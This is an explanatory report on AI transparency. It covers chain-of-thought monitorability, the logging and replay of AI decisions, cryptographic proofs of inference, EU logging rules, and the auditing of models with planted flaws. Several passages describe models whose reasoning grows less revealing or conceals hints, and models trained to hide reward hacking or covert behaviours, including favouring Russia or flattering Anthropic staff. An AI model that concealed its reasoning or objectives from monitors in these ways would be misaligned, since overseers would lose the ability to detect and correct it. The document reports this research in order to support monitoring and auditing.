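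The same paper shows that scoring only the output, the natural remedy, can also make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce harmless-looking answers may start to produce harmless-looking reasoning too. And because the answer follows from the text before it, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. A developer that intends to score only the output can also let the reasoning leak into the grading by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the known dangers, along with rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted.

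It is less clear how much harm ordinary reinforcement learning does. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, and OpenAI's own work illustrates this. The study with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that controllability fell with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concluded that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Both findings may be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four models on just 240 examples of following instructions while reasoning, and their average controllability on different tasks rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent.

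Training can also reward reasoning for being informative about the model's output, as in the extra training stage described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026). The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, if a reader thinks a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning raises the probability of refusal to 90 percent, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provided 0.53 bits of information.

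Because this method involves no monitor, the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning the researchers had made less revealing in different ways, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning they had left intact. However, the objective could also reward reasoning that states the answer in its first line, which would be very informative about the output without explaining why the model chose it.

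### Work that moves out of the text

A developer first pretrains the model to predict ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In its November study, OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity or certain changes to their architecture reason better without writing. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and asks every leading laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to reasoning without writing in its own models.

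Changing the architecture is a more deliberate choice. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for example, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. In the earlier example, three loops would let the four-step model do all 12 steps without writing any of them down.

Shortly before Astra's release, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described the model as using this method, also called "recurrent depth," in part of its architecture. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date."

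The claim rests on press reports. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges the fall in monitorability but doesn't mention recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" without denying that Astra uses the technique. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he also said that the depth of Astra's hidden calculation is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Pachocki and Greenblatt had signed the 2025 paper on monitorability.

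If so, looping probably explains little of the decline. Depth limits how many steps fit between two tokens, but a better-trained network can do more useful work in the same number of steps. But some looped designs may let the model reuse deep hidden results when it starts on the next token, in which case a limit per token would not limit the whole chain of unwritten reasoning.

The blogger and machine learning researcher Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also need to write less. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping by doubling Ouro-1.4B's loops from four to eight. When the prompt told the model to conceal the hint, its score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering. The other five kinds of task showed no such decline. Looped models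 were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although the comparison is noisy because their training also differed. The experiment suggests that looping can matter, but it is weaker evidence that looping mattered in Astra, because the models tested were very small.

OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing a figure for opaque serial depth, which measures how much sequential reasoning an architecture permits without writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines the measure, and publishing it would reveal less than publishing the full design. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a broader set of disclosures, with an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026),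 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for reports on monitorability to be filed with the AI Office.

### Reasoning that users never see

Customers often don't have access to a model's written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main vendors showed in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic had settings for full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models showed nothing by default. Google displayed the thinking process in its developer console.

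This is a clear case of deliberate opacity, because the company has the text and reads it. OpenAI says that it monitors complete records of Astra's work internally, including the reasoning. It says it protects the exact reasoning text for cyber safety and to prevent distillation, in which others train a model on Astra's outputs to copy its abilities (OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*). Secrecy may also help monitoring. If customers read the raw text, the company has a reason to train the model to keep it polite and presentable, and such training can make the text less revealing.

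But this argument supports hiding the text from customers, and much of the harm falls on researchers. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a planted hint in 60 percent of runs and the summary keeps half of those mentions. An outsider sees 30 percent and can't tell this model from one that mentions the hint in 30 percent of runs and whose summaries keep every mention. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only open models, so their results provide little direct evidence about the most capable ones. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released many of OpenAI's tests for others to use, but outsiders who receive only summaries cannot properly run them on OpenAI's own models.

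Giving vetted researchers the full text under a confidentiality agreement would answer most of these objections. The researchers would have grey-box access, while ordinary customers would still see summaries.

### By-product or choice

Unwritten reasoning has probably grown largely because models have become more capable. OpenAI's November study linked the growth to lower perplexity, and no developer is likely to stop improving a model's predictions to keep its reasoning in writing.

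The same explanation is less convincing for controllability. In OpenAI's earlier tests on open models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but the effect tapered off with size. A jump from 16 to 61 percent between one model and the next is therefore probably due partly to what the later model was trained on, especially since 240 examples were enough to triple other models' scores. Some of that increase may still be hard to avoid, because customers want models that follow instructions, and a model that gets better at this in its answers may also get better at it in its reasoning.

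Bakker and Anwar's results suggest that developers could recover part of the loss, but the researchers had damaged their test models' reasoning on purpose. Nobody has shown that the same training would work on a model whose reasoning became less revealing because it no longer needed to write. Such a model could still learn to write everything down, but monitors would then be relying on the training, and no longer on the limits of the network, to keep the text accurate.

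OpenAI could estimate the size of each contribution by comparing versions of Astra from different stages of training, or by training smaller models with and without each change. Outsiders don't have those versions or the raw reasoning, so they can't make these estimates for Astra.

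## Logs, replay and proofs about past decisions

An investigator with a good log can often reconstruct a decision step by step, and sometimes find the mistake, even if nobody understands the model.

### One refusal, field by field

Suppose a bank uses a language model as a loan agent. A woman applies for a loan with repayments of €320 a month. The agent reads her application and credit file, looks up the bank's lending policy, sends her income to an affordability calculator and recommends refusal. A loan officer confirms the refusal. A useful log would hold eight things, including the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the model).

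| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Application and credit file as received | What facts did the model have? | Whether the facts were true |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, version 7 | Did it have the current policy? | Whether it followed the policy |
| System prompt | "Check affordability before recommending" | What had the bank told it to do? | Why it obeyed or didn't |
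| Model version | Exact release | Has the model changed since? | How that release works |
| Settings | Degree of randomness, random seed | Could chance have affected the result? | How often the result would differ |
| Tool calls | Sent income of €2,400; received spare income of €210 | Where did the key figure come from? | Why the model sent that number |
| Output | Refusal, with written reasons | What did the bank tell her? | Whether those were the real reasons |
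| Human override | Officer 12 confirmed after 40 seconds | Who could have stopped it? | How carefully the officer looked |

When the woman complains, the bank finds the mistake in the tool call. Her application gives her income as €2,900, but the agent sent €2,400 to the calculator, which subtracted €2,190 in living costs and returned €210. With the right income it would have returned €710, more than enough for the repayments. The bank can correct the mistake the same day, although nobody knows why the model miscopied the number.

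Now suppose every figure was right, and the model refused her because of one missed payment despite ten years of steady work. No field records why the missed payment carried so much weight. The model's written reasons might not help, since such reasons sometimes omit what changed the answer. The bank could run the application again without the missed payment. If the model then approves the loan, she will know which entry to contest, but not why the model gives such entries so much weight.

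Firms tend to neglect the last field. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticises them for using an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends instead naming the reviewer and documenting their authority to decide, the conditions for stepping in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime copy a machine's memory before its disks, because the memory vanishes first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, starting with the evidence that disappears fastest:

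1. The chip's working memory, including the activations, which the next request may overwrite
2. The complete text the model received, with instructions and retrieved documents
3. Messages in transit between the agent and its tools
4. The state of the serving program in the computer's main memory
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The collection of documents the agent searches
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory
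8. The weights
9. The training data and the history of how the developer built the model

The first three usually survive only if somebody arranged to capture them before anything went wrong. The last two are durable, but the developer usually keeps them, so the first people harmed often can't get the evidence that would best explain the cause.

In the paper's invented case of the financial assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The advisory firm can show from its logs that the suspicious document in its collection doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured. The provider has since updated the model. The regulator can confirm the harmful pattern on a stand-in model, but can't tell whether the provider's model or its inputs were at fault.

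Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across real investigations. The order will also vary with local practice. If a bank edits its policy documents every day but keeps logs for years, the 3 March versions will be gone long before the log, so it makes sense to store the retrieved passages in the log, not just a link to them.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

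An investigator replays a decision by running it again from its log and checking whether the result is the same. This is trivial with logistic regression but often fails with language models, even when the log is complete.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving program usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. Computers normally generate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same draws.

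Recording the seed makes the draws repeatable, but *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Kroll and co-authors, warns that an operator can still rerun a program until it gives the preferred outcome. A lender could run an application with 20 different seeds and log only a run that ended in refusal. To prevent this, the seed has to come from a source the lender doesn't control, such as the random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every few minutes.

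Replay can fail even at temperature zero because computers round their results, and the order of addition can change what they get. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes the changes in the order of addition to server load. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the chip splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are. This slightly changes the result of each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can affect which one ranks higher, and all the text after that may differ.

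Horace He prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City." When He kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 responses were the same.

The fix slows the server down. In He's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34 percent.

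An average like this doesn't show how one request can slow down others when a provider serves many customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that requiring just one of 11 simultaneous requests to be reproducible slowed the whole group, cutting throughput by 56 percent. Its alternative generates text at full speed, then checks only the requests that must be reproducible and redoes them where necessary, so the extra work depends on how many there are. *CoRun* (2026) is suited to cases where every request must be reproducible. It controls the size of the blocks the chip works on and processes 15 to 324 percent more text than the original fix.

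*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. If so, a provider whose decisions can't be replayed has mostly chosen speed over reproducibility. A bank that rents the provider's model may have no say in that choice.

Exact replay isn't always necessary. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in the model's text from variation in the organisation's final decision. If fixed rules make the decision and the model only summarises the file, small differences in wording may not matter. If the model makes the decision, an investigator can replay the case 100 times. Chance is a poor explanation for the original refusal if the model refuses the loan 98 times. If it refuses only 55 times, the applicant has good grounds for complaint, however the model reached its decision.

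An auditor can't reliably replay a past decision if the model has changed. Providers sometimes update or retire a model without telling customers, and even the same weights can give different results on another type of chip. A customer can ask for a pinned version, which the provider promises not to alter. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs about $3 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $0.02 per gigabyte. Keeping chips ready to run it costs far more, and a customer that stays on an old version also misses corrections made in newer ones.

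A version name in a log is still only the provider's claim about which model was used. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation," a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The European Union's AI Act suggests a need for such attestation but doesn't define it.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

*Accountable Algorithms* points out that logs are ordinary files, so anyone with access can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. This is a practical concern for AI systems too, since an incident in July 2026 involved altered transcripts.

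A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the document gives a different code. In a chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. Suppose a lender records three credit scores and computes each code as

code = remainder of (3 × previous code + score) ÷ 97

starting from a previous code of 0.

| Entry | Score | Code | Code if someone changes the first score to 612 |
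|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 655 | 48 | 66 |
| 3 | 530 | 92 | 49 |

Changing the first score changes every later code. The lender could recompute all the codes, so it has to regularly give the latest one to somebody else, such as a regulator. A regulator who received 92 on Friday will notice if the chain ends in 49 on Monday.

This toy function is easy to cheat. A first score of 509 gives the same code as 412, because they differ by 97. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible codes that nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same one.

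A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when the lender wrote it or a decision the lender never logged. Giving each applicant a receipt with the code of her own entry would help with unlogged decisions, because she could demand to see where the entry appears in the chain.

### Proving which model the firm used

A regulator can check a logged decision by rerunning the model, but the owner may refuse to hand over the weights. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes combining two cryptographic tools so the owner can prove something about the model while keeping it secret.

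A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. To make one, a document's owner can add a long random key to the document and publish a hash of the two together. The owner can't later substitute another document, because its hash wouldn't match. Outsiders can't recover the document by hashing likely guesses, because they don't know the key. If a court later demands the document, the owner reveals it with the key, and anyone can check both against the published hash.

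The owner could still seal nonsense in the envelope or claim to have lost the key. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what the envelope should have contained. Kroll and co-authors therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender commits to its decision rule, the applicant's data and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. It can also prove some properties of the rule, for example that the applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

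Random checks can come close to verifying a calculation without redoing it. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose a firm claims that W × X = Y, where W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), X has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 2), and compares W × (X × r) with Y × r. Both are (63, 143). If the firm had put 51 in place of 50, Y × r would be (63, 145) and the check would fail. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this check takes about 50 million.

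That check still requires access to the weights. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random checks to committed values, so the verifier learns only that the checks succeed. The firm has to commit to the weights and every intermediate result. *zkComposer* (2026) describes this as requiring substantially more resources than running the model, partly because it takes so much memory.

The extra computing time that proofs require has changed quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reported that zkLLM, a leading system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It estimated that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments, and called this impractical. That estimate multiplies the time for one pass by the number of tokens. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token,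 which implies that the 803 seconds already covered about 2,000 tokens. Proving a finished text of that length in one pass would then take minutes.

*Sable*, from November 2026, needs only 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter to prove each token on a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a 1,000-token decision would take about 15 to 24 seconds to prove. Part of the speedup comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a rival system, hides them at a similar speed per active parameter, but with at most 1,024 tokens of context, which is short for a loan file.

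*Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved a run of a language model with only 250,000 parameters in about 14 seconds on a laptop. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens on models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting the time to commit to the weights. For the models with one to two billion parameters, more than half the time went to softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work.

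A firm can reduce computing time further by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a complete run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only a path of neurons through the network. zkLLM needed 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the faster proof reveals the weights along that path, and it is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

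In June, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still described proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure. They are too slow to use on every chatbot reply, but a bank could wait 20 seconds for a proof about a mortgage decision. The scoring formulas in cases like OQ's are also much smaller than language models. If a laptop can prove the computation of a network with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds, it should be able to handle a formula with 250 criteria. SCHUFA could probably have proved to OQ, without disclosing its formula, that it applied one fixed formula to her data.

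The proof would rule out the possibility that she was scored under a special rule, or that the court was given a different formula from the one used. It would also weaken trade secrecy as a reason for refusing all checks. But she still would not learn whether her data were correct or why they led to a low score, which is what she had asked for.

### Logging duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.

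Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A lender might therefore log too little to reconstruct a refusal and still argue that it complies. Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering.

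Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must meet the same minimum unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean a longer period. Six months is a short time for anyone who has to complain, wait for an answer and then find a lawyer.

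These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the logging rules for years.

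### Finding a fault in the traces

Logs speed up debugging, which gives developers their own reason to keep them. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks carried out by typing commands. Officially, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9 percent and GPT-5 Codex 43.4 percent, a gap of 6.5 points. When Transluce, which develops tools for analysing AI behaviour, ran the test itself, the gap was 11.4 points.

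Its program took tasks that one model had solved and the other had failed, gave a language model the logs of both runs and prompted it to identify the cause of the failure. It then looked for patterns across more than 100 pairs. The older model tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting files. The newer one tended to run out of time during long jobs, such as installing large packages. The instructions had not mentioned a time limit. A count confirmed that the newer model timed out more often, in 49 percent of runs compared with 29 percent for the older one.

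On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored 7 points higher. The investigation took less than an hour and needed no access to the models' weights. Anyone who had seen only the scores might have tried to repair the model, even though the test caused at least part of the problem.

Transluce was demonstrating its own product and didn't measure how long the same diagnosis would take without the product. The 7-point lead is also weaker evidence than the timeout counts, because dropping tasks with timeouts probably removes the longest ones, which the newer model might have failed anyway. Rerunning the test with a longer time limit would settle this.

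### What logs cost

If each loan decision involves 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes of text, a million decisions take up 40 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to store at the price assumed earlier. Storing the activations for those decisions would cost about $260,000 a month if the model has 80 layers and keeps 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. At two bytes a number, that is 1.3 megabytes per token and 13 gigabytes per decision. If the bank pins the weights and runs inference deterministically, it can store only the text and recompute the activations if an investigator needs them.

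Privacy is a more serious problem. A complete log of loan decisions contains the applicants' incomes, debts and perhaps illnesses, and a thief would find all of it in one place. Data protection law may also require the bank to delete a file that an investigator would later want. Commitments reduce the conflict between deletion and tamper evidence. If the chain contains only commitments, the bank can delete a customer's file and its key without breaking the chain. The commitment left behind reveals nothing about her, but nobody can then reconstruct the bank's decision on her loan.

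Firms may worry most about legal exposure. A log showing that the wrong income went to the calculator helps the applicant sue, while a bank that never kept a log can truthfully say that it doesn't know what happened. *Accountable Algorithms* explains that if a party fails to preserve electronic information in order to deprive its opponent of it, an American court may presume that the information was unfavourable to that party. This deters a bank from deleting a log after a complaint, but it may not apply to a bank that never recorded anything, since nothing was lost. Logs can also protect firms, because a bank that applied its policy correctly is much better placed if it can prove it.

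## Whether inspection helps people find and fix faults

When Transluce compared logs to explain a poor test score, it found a plausible cause within an hour, but nobody knew the actual cause in advance. To measure how well inspection works, researchers need a system with a known fault, often one they planted themselves. They can then count how many inspectors find it and check whether fixing it damages anything else. The experiments before 2025 mostly involved people inspecting small models or image classifiers. In newer ones, AI agents do much of the inspecting.

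### The asthma rule

In the best-known case, people found the fault by accident. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

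Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when researchers asked them about the rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die of pneumonia, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would take away the care that had lowered their death rate.

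The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment, and a network might therefore recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

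In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model that included a few joint terms. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a chart that a doctor could read. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the earlier project had missed. The chart for heart rate showed no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because the records gave every normal heart rate as zero.

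An editor can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to z = −1.4, a risk of 20 percent, and asthma contributes −0.4. Her predicted risk is then 14 percent, and a hospital that admits only patients above 15 percent sends her home. Deleting the asthma term raises her predicted risk to 20 percent, and changing it to +0.4 raises it to 27 percent.

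This is good evidence that a readable model can expose a fault that accuracy tests miss. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the asthma rule made the model look more accurate. But the case doesn't show how often readers find such faults. The 1990s project had readable models too, and its researchers still overlooked two of the three suspicious patterns.

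### Shapley values

For models that use tables, a common post-hoc explanation is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, it divides the prediction among the inputs. A program adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a borrower will default from her debt and a missed payment.

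| Inputs included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Debt only | 16% |
| Missed payment only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

Debt adds 6 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 11. The missed payment adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 9. The two values add up to the 20 points between the starting risk and hers.

The program usually leaves out an input by replacing it with values from other borrowers and averaging the predictions, so the result depends on which borrowers the developer chooses for comparison. Shapley values also don't measure how much the applicant's predicted risk would change if one fact changed. Her predicted risk would fall by 14 points, from 30 to 16 percent, if she had a typical payment record, but the missed payment's Shapley value is only 9 points.

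In an additive model without joint terms, an input's Shapley value for z is the height of its curve for that person minus the curve's average height. An explanation for an asthmatic patient would therefore have shown asthma lowering her risk. Someone would still have had to look at a patient with asthma and realise the result was wrong.

### Planted cues in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what fault to look for. They trained image models to rely on meaningless cues such as a hospital's tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could recognise the age group from the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as faulty only if adding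 the cue to other images switched more than 85 percent of them to the class paired with that cue.

The researchers tested heat maps of the pixels that mattered most, scores for how much a named concept affected the prediction, and rankings of the training images that had influenced it. They did not test Shapley values. The methods they tested could reveal a visible cue if the tester already suspected it and chose the right images or concepts. When the tester had only images without the cue, none of the methods reliably indicated a fault. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the tester was looking for it. Heat maps tended to highlight the hospital tag even in models that ignored it, so they could raise false alarms.

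The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some received a warning that the model might rely on a meaningless cue.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
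| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. This is a fair summary, but the ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations than their conclusion suggests. Without any warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by a point and didn't change the sound model's. The training images made people equally doubtful about both models.

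*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. But even a type of explanation that works when supplied honestly can mislead an auditor if the party supplying it manipulates it.

### People who can see the whole model

A readable model needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it, but people may still overlook its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and some people could see its weights while others saw only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the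 researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and so priced the apartment much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and had the same result.

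The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments. In the third, people estimated the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those with the transparent version corrected its mistakes better than those who had it in the first two experiments. A bank could copy either remedy cheaply, for example by having a loan officer write down an opinion before seeing the score.

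The participants were members of the public working through a series of apartments online. A doctor who spends an afternoon checking a model's charts before a hospital adopts it has a different task. Readability may well help that doctor more than it helps a colleague who glances at the same charts between patients.

### AI agents looking for planted flaws

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records of stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times with only black-box access.

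Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. People did much worse with explanations of image models, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described a real effect in the model, such as a small jump in risk, that was too weak to meet the researchers' threshold. About 15 percent of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, so a hospital can't assume that the first item on the list is serious. The hospital can have a program test each claim with further queries before a doctor spends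 time on it.

A script written to find the flaws found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because the people who wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and used the same measures in the script as in the check. But Astra's prompt also named those three kinds, so a hospital can't use the experiment to judge how well Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of.

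The agent was also poor at separating a model's mistakes from real discoveries about patients. In the unaltered models, it listed 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen relationships.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

A language model can answer any question in any words, so an auditor can't simply vary its inputs one by one. In 2025, Marks and co-authors held an auditing contest with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

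The contest is evidence that determined people can find a fault even in a model trained to hide it. But it involved only one model and four teams, which is too few to establish which tools work best in general, and people who have learned the answer can't take part again. AI agents can repeat an audit as often as needed, which let Anthropic measure how much natural language autoencoders help on a similar task.

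AuditBench applies this approach to 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a milder or a stronger method (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

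The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and set-up. The table gives some of the average success rates.

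| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
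| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

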